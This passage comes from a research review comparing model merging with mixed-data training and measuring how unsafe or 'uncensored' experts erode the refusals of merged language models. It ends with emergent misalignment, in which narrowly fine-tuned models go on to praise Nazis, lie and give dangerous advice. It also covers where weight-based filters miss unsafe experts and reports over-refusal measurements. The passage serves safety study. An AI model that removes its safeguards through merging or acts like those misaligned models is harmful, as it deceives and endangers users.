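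Merging a specialised model back towards the original also can't be expected to make it safer than the original. Farn and colleagues report an exception, which they don't explain. A medical version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 9.8% of HEx-PHI requests and the original with 5.9%, but the average of the two models complied with only 1.9%. SafeMERGE's low harm scores are easier to understand, because its safety adapter adds training that the original chat model never had. The best adapter alone reduced Qwen-2's compliance with DirectHarm requests from 18.2% to 6.8%.

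The choice of safe model therefore matters a lot. Djuhera and colleagues note that some chat models, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, are not particularly safe, and averaging with one of those would restore little safety. Moving towards a more cautious model could also bring back needless refusals. The main results for these methods don't include how often the merged models refuse harmless requests, so it's unclear how much of the added safety is just extra caution. The tests by Farn and colleagues and by Djuhera and colleagues used only direct requests, not "jailbreak" prompts designed to get around refusals.

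Merging with the original model brings back its biases along with its refusals. Djuhera and colleagues warn that SafeMERGE doesn't filter or debias the models it combines, and Farn and colleagues give a similar warning about averaging. As with any experts that share a base, averaging doesn't remove a stereotype that the chat model already had. If the specialisation had reduced a bias, for example by teaching a medical model to take women's chest pain as seriously as men's, averaging could bring part of it back. Moving the Chichewa and Māori models towards Gemma helped because Gemma scored better than the language experts. It would be sensible to run the same bias tests on both models before using any of these methods, since merging may make the specialised model more biased wherever the safer one is.

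## Merging separately trained experts compared with training on mixed data

A developer who has both safety data and general data can train one model on a mixture of the two instead of merging separate models, and this is the usual approach. In the SafeMERGE experiments, it reduced harm more than plain averaging did. Merging should therefore be compared with mixed-data training as well as with an unrepaired model.

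### Why the results might differ

According to Crisostomi's argument about gradients, merging and mixed training give the same result after one training step, provided that the merge weights match the shares of data in the mixture. They differ from the second step onwards, because mixed training then calculates each change from weights that reflect both kinds of data, while each expert's training uses weights that reflect only its own. If training on general data has made some refusal less likely, the next step of mixed training can correct this. The safety expert is trained without that change, and merging includes no later step that could correct it.

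The main argument for merging is that developers can tune each expert separately, choosing its training method, data and number of steps. They can also change the balance between experts afterwards in minutes by adjusting the merge weights, whereas changing the ratio of mixed data requires another training run.

*Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging* (2025) compared unmerged experts with a version of Tulu-3-8B trained on all their data together. Most experts matched or beat the mixed model in their own field, but the coding expert was considerably worse, so coding apparently benefits from the other data. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained experts in five fields, including safety, from Qwen 3.5 models with up to 4 billion parameters. They trained each expert for between 25% and 500% of the number of steps that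 was best for it alone. Simple averaging worked much worse when the experts had trained for too long, but methods that drop some of the weight changes worked best with experts trained well past that point, so the expert that performs best alone is not always the best one to merge.

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared merging with joint training in a controlled experiment outside safety. The study trained Qwen3-8B to carry out digital tasks, with one expert for each of two difficulty levels and a third model trained on both. Merging the two experts did about as well as joint training. But the test had only 168 tasks, of which the trained models solved 12% to 16%, so it could have detected only a large difference.

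### Safety and general ability in six languages

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on safety. They started with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model with no particular safety training. They trained one copy on general instructions, one on harmful requests with safe answers, and one on a mixture with five general examples for every safety example. They then merged the first two copies and compared the result with the third, once after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on example answers, and once after DPO.

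GPT-4 judged the responses in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. In the table, "harm cut" is the percentage reduction in harmful responses compared with Aya 23. "Win rate" is how often GPT-4 rated the model's answers to general prompts above Aya 23's.

| Model | Harm cut, SFT | Win rate, SFT | Harm cut, DPO | Win rate, DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General data only | 41.4% | 70.0% | 39.2% | 70.7% |
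| Safety data only | 64.4% | 64.8% | 68.2% | 75.0% |
| Mixed data | 56.6% | 67.4% | 54.7% | 71.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% | 76.0% | 48.6% | 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% | 72.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% | 74.9% | 65.1% | 63.6% |
| DARE and TIES merge | 56.1% | 70.0% | 55.9% | 78.5% |

Aakanksha and colleagues' conclusion that merging outperforms mixing holds for SLERP but not for merging in general. SLERP beat the mixed model on both measures at both stages, though its safety advantage was only two or three points. After SFT, the other three merges were less safe than the mixed model, TIES by 11 points. After DPO, TIES was 10 points safer than the mixed model but had a lower win rate.

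SLERP probably outperforms linear merging by this much because the researchers let the blend vary from layer to layer for every algorithm except linear merging. Its advantage may therefore have little to do with interpolating along an arc.

The mixed model is also a rather weak baseline. Aakanksha and colleagues tried four merging algorithms and searched over merge weights, but they trained the mixed model on only one data ratio. After DPO, the model trained on safety data alone beat the mixed model on both harm reduction and win rate, so a mixture with more safety data would probably have done better. The safety-only model also matched or beat the linear and TIES merges on both measures. The SLERP and DARE-TIES merges had win rates about three points higher than the safety-only model, but their harm reductions were at least ten points smaller.

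Results varied widely by language, which the averages don't show. In English, all eight merges were less safe than the mixed model, while in Hindi seven of the eight were safer. After SFT, SLERP cut harm by 65.1% in Hindi, compared with 47.3% for the mixed model, but in English it cut harm by 64.4%, compared with 69.1%. Its small overall lead at that stage came entirely from Hindi and French. A developer whose users mostly write in English would have gotten a safer model by training on mixed data.

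In a separate test of linear merging, a weight of only 0.3 on the safety expert was enough to make the merged model safer than the model trained on mixed data, and the merged model had a higher win rate at every weight tested. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where linear merging is less safe than mixing at both stages. The test does show that the balance between safety and general performance is easy to adjust, since a higher weight on the safety expert reduced both harm and general performance.

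### Merging by language instead of by objective

Aakanksha and colleagues also divided the data by language. They trained six experts, each on safety and general data in a single language, and merged them with TIES. The merged model cut harm by up to 6.6 points more than one model trained on the mixed data in all six languages, and its win rate was up to 3.8 points higher.

This experiment addresses a different question, because every expert had already learned to balance safety with general ability and the merge only had to combine languages. TIES improved safety here, although it had produced the least safe model when merging a safety expert with a general one after SFT. This may be because safety and helpfulness conflict more than languages do, and training on safety and helpfulness together resolves the conflict before the merge. The number of experts also differed, so the comparison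 isn't clean.

Languages also interfered with one another somewhat. A merge of only the English, French and Spanish experts did better than the merge of all six by about 2 points on safety and 6 on general performance.

### Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

In another paper with the main title *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried many more methods. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and used DPO on ten preference datasets. They sorted the datasets into five groups by whether the data taught helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or a combination, trained an expert on each group, and merged the five experts with twelve existing algorithms and a new one. They also trained models on three kinds of mixture. The best mixture used Hummer, a method that measures how much preference datasets conflict and selects data to limit the conflict.

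The researchers measured helpfulness with eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation. For honesty, they counted how often the model answered 500 difficult questions without making things up. For harmlessness, they averaged the rate of safe responses on Salad-Bench and the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests in OR-Bench that the model answered. The overall gain is the average of the relative improvements in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

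| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty | Salad-Bench | OR-Bench | Overall gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama-3-8B* | | | | | |
| Original | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Best mixture | 60.4 | 55.6 | 92.1 | 50.1 | 10.2% |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4% |
| TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5% |
| TSVM | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0% |
| RESM | 59.6 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 69.3 | 15.0% |
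| *Mistral-7B* | | | | | |
| Original | 41.7 | 62.2 | 78.1 | 74.7 | – |
| Best mixture | 42.5 | 62.1 | 81.9 | 75.3 | 1.5% |
| Plain average | 42.4 | 60.6 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 0.0% |
| TIES | 42.4 | 58.7 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 1.0% |
| TSVM | 43.0 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 78.5 | 2.5% |
| RESM | 43.2 | 61.5 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 3.4% |

TSVM splits each expert's change to a layer into directions, keeps the strongest, and makes different experts' directions perpendicular before adding them. RESM, the new algorithm, also varies the number of directions by layer and reweights the experts. Its weighting formula favors an expert with many unusually large changes, although the paper's appendix describes the opposite. If the formula is right, a heavily trained expert could dominate the merge, as it can with TIES.

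On each of the two models, only three of the twelve existing merging algorithms beat the best mixture, and only TSVM did so on both. Plain averaging did worse than the best mixture on both. Since there were four times as many merging algorithms as mixtures, it isn't surprising that the best result came from a merge.

On Llama-3, the merged models lead mostly because they refused fewer harmless requests. This raised their harmlessness score, which accounts for all of TSVM's lead over the best mixture and about three quarters of RESM's. Their safe-response rates on Salad-Bench were lower than the mixture's and slightly lower than the original model's. Reducing needless refusals is worthwhile, since the original Llama-3 answered only 27% of the OR-Bench requests, but a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score on OR-Bench. The Mistral result is better evidence for merging,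 because TSVM and RESM beat the mixture on both parts of the harmlessness score, though they were a little less honest.

Yang and colleagues report that honesty training and harmlessness training weaken each other, but their results are more mixed. Honesty training raised the safe-response rate of both models, from 78.1% to 84.0% for Mistral, and harmlessness scores fell only because the models refused more harmless requests. Harmlessness training lowered Mistral's honesty score from 62.2 to 59.0, but Llama-3's fell by the equivalent of about one question. Yang and colleagues also report that helpfulness training improves helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This fits the averages for Llama-3, but Mistral became less honest, and both models gave fewer safe responses on Salad-Bench.

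On Llama-3, every merged model scored lower on helpfulness than the best model trained on mixed data. Yang and colleagues suggest that nearly all preference data teach some form of helpfulness, so the experts pull the weights towards different versions of it.

Training on one group of data after another is a third option. Llama-3 gained 12.2% overall after three such stages, more than it did from the best data mixture and almost as much as from TSVM. Mistral gained only 0.4%.

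### Command A

Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter language model for businesses, far larger than the models in the other experiments. Cohere first trained a general instruction-following model. It then trained six experts from this model, for code, mathematics, safety, multilingual use, answering from retrieved documents, and general use with long texts. It merged the six, trained six new experts from the result with reinforcement learning or preference training, and merged those too. A last phase of training, which Cohere calls polishing, produced the final model.

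The safety team divided its data into examples the model should refuse and examples it should answer. During preference training, the team used SFT on the first kind to reinforce safety and preference pairs from the second kind to reinforce helpfulness, weighting the two equally. The resulting expert had its own training recipe but still learned from both refusals and helpful answers.

Cohere used linear merging because it found no significant improvement from SLERP or task vectors. Its researchers chose the merge weights by hand. They raised the weight of the expert for any field with poor results, then tried small changes around the best candidate. Raising an expert's weight usually improved results in its own field, but the losses in other fields were much harder to predict. Merging took little compute, but evaluating each candidate took far more because Cohere tracked about 500 measures.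 Merging therefore saves less compute over mixed training than the merging step alone would suggest.

The researchers also left out one expert at a time and found cases where one expert damaged another's skills. Even small differences in style or formatting between experts could cause this. To prevent it, they gave each expert a little data from the other fields. They concluded that keeping the experts consistent mattered more than making each one as good as possible.

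Merging lowered performance by only 1.8% on average compared with the experts, but that average covers hundreds of measures, so it is weak evidence about safety in particular. Most measures stayed within 2.5% of the best expert's score, and code scores fell the most. A brief round of SFT after merging, with a learning rate 10 to 20 times lower than before, brought many scores up to the experts' level or above.

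### What polishing added

The polishing was extensive. Cohere had the merged model write four answers to each prompt, trained it on the ones that a reward model (a model trained to predict human preferences) scored highest, and then alternated between two kinds of preference training until human ratings stopped improving. Before polishing, human raters preferred the merged model to GPT-4o on 43.2% of general prompts, 41.4% of reasoning prompts and 30.0% of coding prompts, counting ties as half a win. After polishing, the figures were 50.4%, 51.4% and 46.8%, respectively.

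Cohere also says that polishing improved the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully more than anything else did. The finished Command A gave safe responses to 70.4% of test prompts, compared with 30.2% for an earlier Cohere model, and refused 1.1% of the harmless requests in one test. When researchers changed the race on a résumé, the model's summaries differed meaningfully on about 1% of measurements. Changing the gender made no meaningful difference. These results are for the polished model, so we can't tell from them how safe or fair the merged model was before polishing.

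Merging itself combined six experts with little loss and let separate teams work in parallel. Cohere didn't train a comparable model on mixed data, so Command A shows that merging can work in a large commercial model, but not that it works better than mixing the data.

Aakanksha and colleagues found a similar benefit from further training on a small scale. Applying DPO after a SLERP merge cut harm by 61.2%, compared with 57.8% when they applied DPO to each expert before merging, but it also gave a lower win rate (74.0% compared with 78.0%). Training after the merge can evidently resolve some conflicts that merging leaves behind.

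### Experts that have seen some of each other's data

Cohere's cross-domain data and the language experts both suggest a compromise in which each expert trains mostly on its own kind of data and partly on the others'. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested this on Qwen3-4B in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*. When they merged an expert trained only on mathematics with one trained only on coding, accuracy on a mathematics test fell from about 85% to below 50% as the coding expert's weight increased. They then trained each expert on a mix of 70% its own kind of data and 30% the other's. Merges of these experts performed well at both skills across a wide range of weights.

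Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with two styles of answering. Merging an expert that reasons at length with one that answers briefly produced a model that had lost much of the ability to switch between the two on request, whereas merging experts trained on 70/30 data preserved it. Refusal also has to depend on the prompt, so a merge of a purely cautious expert and a purely helpful one could plausibly fail similarly. This is a guess, because they didn't include a safety expert.

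### Choosing between merging and mixing

Mixing seems the better default when one team has all the data, can train on it with a single method, and has the resources to try several ratios. It is also the safer choice for skills that benefit from other data, as coding seems to. For social bias, it also matters whether pooling the data weakens the misleading pattern, a question Zaman and colleagues raised.

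Merging makes more sense when the data can't be pooled, when good experts already exist, or when each field needs its own kind of training. It also suits developers who expect to change the balance often, if they have the resources to test each new merge. They should give the experts some shared data and plan for more training after merging, because Cohere needed both.

The case for merging on safety grounds alone is weak. Where merging beat mixing, the safety advantage was usually small or came with a loss elsewhere, and it depended on the algorithm, the language and the model. In both comparisons, the mixed model was tuned less than the merges, so a well-chosen data ratio might have eliminated the advantage.

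## How an unsafe expert lowers the safety of the merged model

Cohere could retrain any expert that caused trouble, but people who merge public models usually can't. A public expert in medicine or mathematics may refuse few harmful requests. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, merged such experts with safer chat models and measured how much of the chat models' safety the merged models kept.

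### Two chat models and two experts

They merged Llama-3-8B-Instruct with OpenBioLLM-8B, a biomedical expert, and separately merged Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 with MAmmoTH2-7B, an expert in science and mathematics. To measure safety, they sent each model 1,733 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to label each response safe or unsafe. They measured skill with multiple-choice tests in each expert's field.

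They chose the merge weights in three ways:

- Grid search tries a short list of settings, such as merge weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and keeps the merge with the highest score on the skill tests.
- Evolutionary search, which Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, samples many sets of merge weights, tests the resulting models, and samples new sets close to the best ones. Hammoud and colleagues had each expert write and answer questions in its own field, and searched for the merge weights that made the merged model most likely to give the same answers.
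- LM-Cocktail takes a weighted average of the whole models. A model gets a larger merge weight if, on its own, it assigns a higher probability to those answers.

None of the three takes safety into account. The table gives safe-response rates and skill scores, with the average of the two original models' safe-response rates for comparison.

| Model | Llama pair: safe | Llama pair: skill | Mistral pair: safe | Mistral pair: skill |
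| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model | 97.9% | 68.9% | 91.5% | 49.6% |
| Expert | 48.3% | 71.8% | 64.8% | 53.1% |
| *Midpoint of the two* | *73.1%* | | *78.2%* | |
| TIES, grid search | 89.3% | 74.1% | 72.7% | 53.7% |
| TIES, evolutionary | 79.8% | 73.2% | 61.6% | 52.0% |
| DARE-TIES, grid search | 89.3% | 74.1% | 72.9% | 53.3% |
| DARE-TIES, evolutionary | 80.1% | 73.8% | 60.6% | 51.7% |
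| SLERP, grid search | 82.3% | 74.1% | 75.1% | 53.7% |
| SLERP, evolutionary | 86.0% | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.9% |
| LM-Cocktail | 92.6% | 74.1% | 72.5% | 53.3% |

All seven Llama merges are safer than the midpoint, and all seven Mistral merges are less safe. The midpoint is only a rough comparison because the merges didn't weight both models equally. OpenBioLLM was much less safe than MAmmoTH, yet it lowered the merged model's safety less. An expert's own safe-response rate is therefore a poor predictor of the merged model's safety, at least when the chat models also differ.

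### Merges less safe than any of their original models

Two of the Mistral merges, at 61.6% and 60.6%, were less safe than MAmmoTH. The effect was much larger when Hammoud and colleagues added a third model, the mathematics expert WizardMath-7B. In that experiment, Mistral alone had a safe-response rate of 91.6%, WizardMath 80.0% and MAmmoTH 65.0%. With evolutionary search, the TIES merge of all three had a rate of 49.1% and the DARE-TIES merge 48.3%.

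Zaman and colleagues proposed that a weighted average of models always falls between its worst and best originals. LM-Cocktail's three-model merge is a weighted average, yet its safe-response rate was 62.3%, below MAmmoTH's 65.0%. The TIES and DARE-TIES merges also fell below MAmmoTH, but they are not weighted averages, so the proposed bound does not cover them.

The LM-Cocktail result alone would be weak evidence against the bound, because the difference is only about 47 of the 1,733 prompts. It probably isn't just measurement noise, since Hammoud and colleagues' separate measurements of the same model differ by no more than 0.4 points. A clearer violation comes from ability scores in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the pretrained version of Gemma-3-27B scored 49.4%, the chat version 47.8%, and their plain average 51.6%. On toxicity,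 however, none of that paper's blends was less safe than the pretrained model. The bound seems to be a fair rule of thumb for blending a model with its own chat version, but it doesn't always hold, even for true averages.

Hammoud and colleagues also tested a merged model that had been downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3,000 times. Its creator had used DARE to combine seven Mistral-based models that gave safe responses between 61.8% and 93.0% of the time. The merged model gave safe responses 53.0% of the time, almost nine points below the least safe of the seven. It also wasn't consistently more capable than the original models.

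### Why a merge can end up outside the range

One plausible reason is that the damage from several experts adds up. Compared with Mistral, WizardMath's safe-response rate is 11.6 points lower and MAmmoTH's is 26.6 points lower. If a merge applied both experts' changes at full strength and their effects on safety simply added, the result would be

91.6 − 11.6 − 26.6 = 53.4%

which is not far from the 49.1% that Hammoud and colleagues measured. Effects on safety needn't add so neatly, and the merge weights may have been quite different, so this is only a rough check. But it shows how a merge can be less safe than its worst expert without any mysterious interaction.

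That can't explain the Mistral merges with only one expert. There, the search may have chosen a merge weight above 1, which moves the model past the expert and away from the chat model. Akiba and colleagues saw something similar when they merged a Japanese language model with two mathematics models. Because the best merge weights added up to nearly 2, they concluded that amplifying the experts worked better than interpolating between them. The merged model answered 52.0% of Japanese mathematics problems correctly, while none of the original models exceeded 30.0%. They selected it for accuracy alone and did not test its safety.

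The choice of base matters as well. Hammoud and colleagues used the chat model as the base, so the task vector is the expert minus the chat model. Suppose the expert's developers had trained it from the pretrained model instead. Let c be the changes that turned the pretrained model into the chat model, and e the changes that turned it into the expert. The task vector is then e − c, and with merge weight w,

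merged weights = pretrained weights + (1 − w)c + we

Raising the merge weight w for the expert's skill also removes more of the chat model's training, including its safety training. At w = 1 none of that training is left, and above 1 the merge subtracts it. MergeAlign avoids this by adding c and e separately, which may partly explain why its Llama-3 merges were so safe.

### What happens when people tune for skill alone

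People who choose merge weights only by skill scores can't tell which of two merges with the same score is safer. In the Llama experiment, four merges all scored 74.1% on the biomedical tests, but their safe-response rates ranged from 82.3% to 92.6%.

With TIES and DARE-TIES, evolutionary search produced models that were both less safe and less skilled than those from grid search, so the evolutionary merges did not trade safety for skill. For the Mistral pair, the evolutionary TIES merge scored 52.0% on the skill tests, below both MAmmoTH (53.1%) and the grid-search merge (53.7%).

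Grid search also selected for skill alone, so tuning for skill doesn't always do this much damage. But the two searches measured skill differently. Grid search compared a handful of settings directly on the skill tests, which gives it an unfair advantage on those tests. Evolutionary search scored merges on how well they reproduced the experts' answers to questions the experts had written. A merge can improve that score by copying an expert's style without becoming more knowledgeable, and copying the expert more closely could also make the merge less safe.

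The quality of the questions mattered too. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the experts' questions with real ones from the validation sets of the biomedical tests, the TIES merge of the Llama pair improved from 79.8% to 89.7% on safety and from 73.2% to 73.8% on skill. Better skill data recovered more than half the safety the merge had lost compared with Llama, even though the search still did not take safety into account.

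### Adding refusals to the tuning data

Hammoud and colleagues propose treating safety as another skill when choosing the merge weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Have a model with few refusals write harmful questions on topics such as violence, fraud and hate speech.
2. Put each question to all the models in the merge, use Llama Guard 2 to find the refusals, and keep one of these at random. If no model refuses, discard the question.
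3. Have the experts write and answer questions in their own fields, as before.
4. Search for merge weights that make both the refusals and the expert answers likely.

The search minimises a combined loss, where each part is lower when the merged model finds the target answers more probable:

total loss = safety loss + α × skill loss

The experiments used an α of 0.3 and 1,000 examples of each kind. The method changes only how the merge settings are chosen and does not train the models' weights. Each search took about 45 minutes on four A100 GPUs.

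| Merge | Safe, skill data only | Safe, with refusals | Skill, skill data only | Skill, with refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Llama and OpenBioLLM* | | | | |
| TIES | 79.8% | 96.0% | 73.2% | 73.6% |
| SLERP | 86.0% | 90.7% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| LM-Cocktail | 92.6% | 94.1% | 74.1% | 74.0% |
| *Mistral and MAmmoTH* | | | | |
| TIES | 61.6% | 78.1% | 52.0% | 54.2% |
| SLERP | 71.9% | 77.6% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
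| LM-Cocktail | 72.5% | 74.4% | 53.3% | 53.2% |
| *Mistral, WizardMath and MAmmoTH* | | | | |
| TIES | 49.1% | 76.6% | 56.2% | 59.6% |
| DARE-TIES | 48.3% | 81.1% | 57.0% | 59.6% |
| LM-Cocktail | 62.3% | 65.3% | 58.0% | 58.3% |

The skill scores for the three-model merges come from ARC, a set of school science questions.

Adding refusals made every merged model safer and barely reduced its skill. The Llama merge with TIES came within two points of Llama itself. LM-Cocktail improved less, probably because it scores each original model separately and never tests the merged one. It therefore can't detect when a particular combination has stopped refusing.

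The improvement from 79.8% to 96.0% exaggerates the benefit because the starting point was unusually bad. Compared with grid search, the gain is 6.7 points, and with real questions in place of generated ones it is 6.5. In the three-model experiment, TIES with grid search was already at 76.5%, almost the same as the 76.6% with refusals. Small differences between settings don't mean much, because the search itself seems to vary by a few points. The Llama merge's safe-response rate was 95.6% with 200 examples, 93.0% with 500 and 96.0% with 1,000.

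This evaluation may also overstate how well the method would work in practice. Llama Guard 2 both selected the refusals for tuning and judged the final responses, so the search may have optimized for this classifier in particular. The skill tests are multiple choice, so they wouldn't show whether the merged model had started refusing harmless questions.

At least one of the original models has to be safe, because the merged model's refusals come from them. With refusals in the tuning data, the two-model Mistral merges scored about midway between Mistral and MAmmoTH on safety, but still at least 13 points below Mistral. Someone who already has Mistral and wants a little more skill in science would give up too much safety by merging.

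### SkillSafe-Bench

Hammoud and colleagues reported only the merges that their searches selected, so their results don't show how safety changes as an expert's merge weight rises. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Skills Meet Safety*, using a benchmark called SkillSafe-Bench. They merged each of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3) separately with a mathematics expert and an "uncensored" expert, which was a public copy of the chat model with its refusals removed. They used four merging methods and five merge weights, which gave 120 merged models.

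Each model received 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, and a response counted as harmful only if two automatic judges both labeled it harmful. The table shows harmful-response rates averaged over linear merging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES.

| Chat model and expert | Chat model alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, uncensored | 19.5% | 25.7% | 32.8% | 47.2% | 58.4% | 60.6% |
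| Llama, uncensored | 17.0% | 19.4% | 24.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% | 53.6% |
| Mistral, uncensored | 48.3% | 51.3% | 56.9% | 59.7% | 62.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 19.5% | 16.9% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17.0% | 7.6% | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48.3% | 51.2% | 61.3% | 64.7% | 65.7% | 64.8% |

The highest rates, 61% for Qwen and 54% for Llama, occur at a merge weight of 1, where the merged model is just the uncensored expert, minus whatever TIES or DARE drops. These rates therefore measure how unsafe the expert is. The columns for weights from 0.2 to 0.8 show the effect of blending better. At 0.4, the uncensored expert raised Qwen's rate by 13 points and Llama's by fewer than 8.

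Within that range, the damage was roughly proportional to the merge weight for Qwen. Llama's merges complied less often than a straight line between the two original models would predict. At a merge weight of 0.6, the measured rate was 30%, compared with about 39% on the line. Mistral's merges tended to comply slightly more often than the line predicts with the uncensored expert, and much more often with the mathematics expert. Hammoud and colleagues' results show the same difference between Llama and Mistral, despite different versions, experts and prompts. Llama's refusals may be more robust to weight changes, but two experiments on each family are not enough to be sure.

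### How much the merging method matters

For each chat model, expert and merge weight, the four methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other. Ma and colleagues conclude that the damage depends on the task vector and not on the merging algorithm. That is reasonable for these merges, but each used only one task vector, so TIES had no conflicting signs to resolve, and linear merging was the same calculation as task arithmetic.

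The merging method can matter a lot when there are several experts. Kozodoi and colleagues merged a safety expert with experts in four other fields and measured how often the merged model refused harmful requests. For the 4-billion-parameter models, the refusal rate never exceeded 25% with simple averaging, but it reached 50% with task arithmetic and 68.5% with TIES. Simple averaging of five experts shrinks the safety expert's changes to a fifth of their size. The finding that all methods are about equally harmful therefore doesn't necessarily apply to larger collections of experts.

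### Why the mathematics expert harmed only Mistral

Ma and colleagues suggest that a strongly aligned chat model stays safe after a harmless merge, whereas a weakly aligned one loses safety after any merge. Their evidence for weakly aligned models comes from only one model, Mistral. A merge weight of 1 gives the mathematics expert itself, so the last column shows that mathematics training alone had already raised Mistral's harmful-response rate to about 65%, and merging passed on this damage. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with harmless training data, which means that an expert can be unsafe even if nobody intended it to be.

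The apparent improvement in Qwen and Llama is mostly a scoring artefact. HarmBench includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text, and the judges often counted responses to them as harmful. The researchers checked a sample for word-for-word copying and found none. They don't claim that learning mathematics makes a model safer.

A different harmless expert, which Ma and colleagues trained on Alpaca's general instructions, did make Qwen slightly less safe. Merging it in at 0.6 raised the harmful-response rate from 20% to 28%. A programming expert raised it only to 24%.

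Automatic judges add some uncertainty to all these figures. The two-judge rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84 of 100 responses. Llama Guard 3, one of the two judges, flagged far more responses than the other. Hammoud and colleagues used only its predecessor, so if that version is similarly strict, their models may be safer than the rates suggest. This would affect the absolute figures more than comparisons between models.

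Ma and colleagues also found that a low harmful-response rate on fixed prompts does not predict how well a model withstands deliberate attempts to get around its refusals, so these tests can overstate safety.

### Filtering out the unsafe part of an expert

If an unsafe expert's changes have a recognisable direction, one could remove them before merging without any safety data. Ma and colleagues tried this with a method they call SubSafe-Merge. For each layer, they compared the chat model with its uncensored copy and found the few directions in which the weights differed most. They then removed those directions from the expert's task vector:

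merged weights = base weights + w × (τ − the part of τ in those directions)

With the uncensored experts at a merge weight of 0.6, this lowered the harmful-response rate from 46% to 18% for Qwen, from 31% to 18% for Llama and from 59% to 48% for Mistral. All three rates returned to about the level of the chat model, and mathematics scores hardly changed.

This success is partly circular, because the directions came from the same kind of uncensored model that the method then had to repair. Measured by squared size, about 99% of that expert's change lay in those directions, compared with about 0.1% for skills such as medicine, law and programming. But another public uncensored Qwen model, whose creators had removed its refusals by further training, also had only about 0.1% of its change there. Its merge had a harmful-response rate of 47%, which the filter lowered only to 45%. For a third model,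 the overlap was 32% and the rate fell from 62% to 42%. The method can detect one way of removing refusals, but a developer who used it as a general test would let other unsafe experts through.

Testing an expert directly is more reliable than judging it by its weights or its name. One public model described as having its refusals removed complied with only 21% of the requests, almost the same as ordinary Qwen. The merged model also needs to be tested, because the expert's result doesn't fully predict how safe the merge will be. Two uncensored experts with harmful-response rates of 61% and 68% produced merged models with rates of 46% and 62%, so a 7-point difference between the experts became a 16-point difference between the merges.

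### Does one bad model spoil the merge?

An unsafe expert lowered safety in every merge that Hammoud and colleagues tested, but sometimes by only a few points. Their results therefore don't support their paper's subtitle, "one bad model spoils the bunch", as a general rule. OpenBioLLM was the least safe expert they used, yet all of its merges with Llama gave safe responses at least 79.8% of the time. With refusals in the tuning data and a longer search, one of these merges reached 97.3%.

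The worst results involved more than one unsafe model. The merges with safe-response rates of 48% and 49% included two experts that were less safe than Mistral. In the public merge of seven models, three had safe-response rates of about 62%. The best evidence that one unsafe expert can spoil a merge comes from pairing Mistral with MAmmoTH, which lowered the merged model's safety to MAmmoTH's level or slightly below. This happened only with evolutionary search using TIES or DARE-TIES. The other five merges of the same two models had rates between 71.9% and 75.1%.

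Research on ordinary ability also suggests that a weak member need not ruin a merge. In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues (2024) merged sixteen versions of a 104-billion-parameter model that had different strengths. They used evolutionary search to find the merge weights with the best average score on chosen pairs or sets of tasks. The best merges included almost all the versions, even ones that did badly on those tasks, and a version's own score did not reliably predict how useful it would be in the merge. When Akiba and colleagues added irrelevant models to their search, accuracy on Japanese mathematics fell gradually, from 50.0% to 46.8% with one such model and to 40.8% with eight.

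These searches measured the abilities they were meant to preserve, so they could reduce a weak model's merge weight if it lowered the score. A search that measures only skill won't reduce an expert's weight for being unsafe, and may increase it if the expert performs well. An unsafe expert is therefore most dangerous when it is also the most skilled and nobody measures safety while choosing the merge weights.

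## Which harmful traits survive merging and which are diluted

Most tests of unsafe experts gave each model a single safety score. But an expert can have several harmful traits, and merging may weaken some more than others. If merging preserves what experts share and weakens what only one has learned, a harmful trait should survive when the other experts have it too. Some of the best evidence comes from models that learned one narrow harmful habit in training and became harmful in general as a result.

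### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that training a language model on one narrow kind of harmful behaviour can make it behave harmfully in unrelated situations, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code for users who asked for programming help. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this behaviour at rates of about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4.1.

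*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that other researchers have since produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. These models are useful for studying merging because each has a narrow harm it learned directly from its training data and a broad harm that never appeared in that data.

### Merging two misaligned experts

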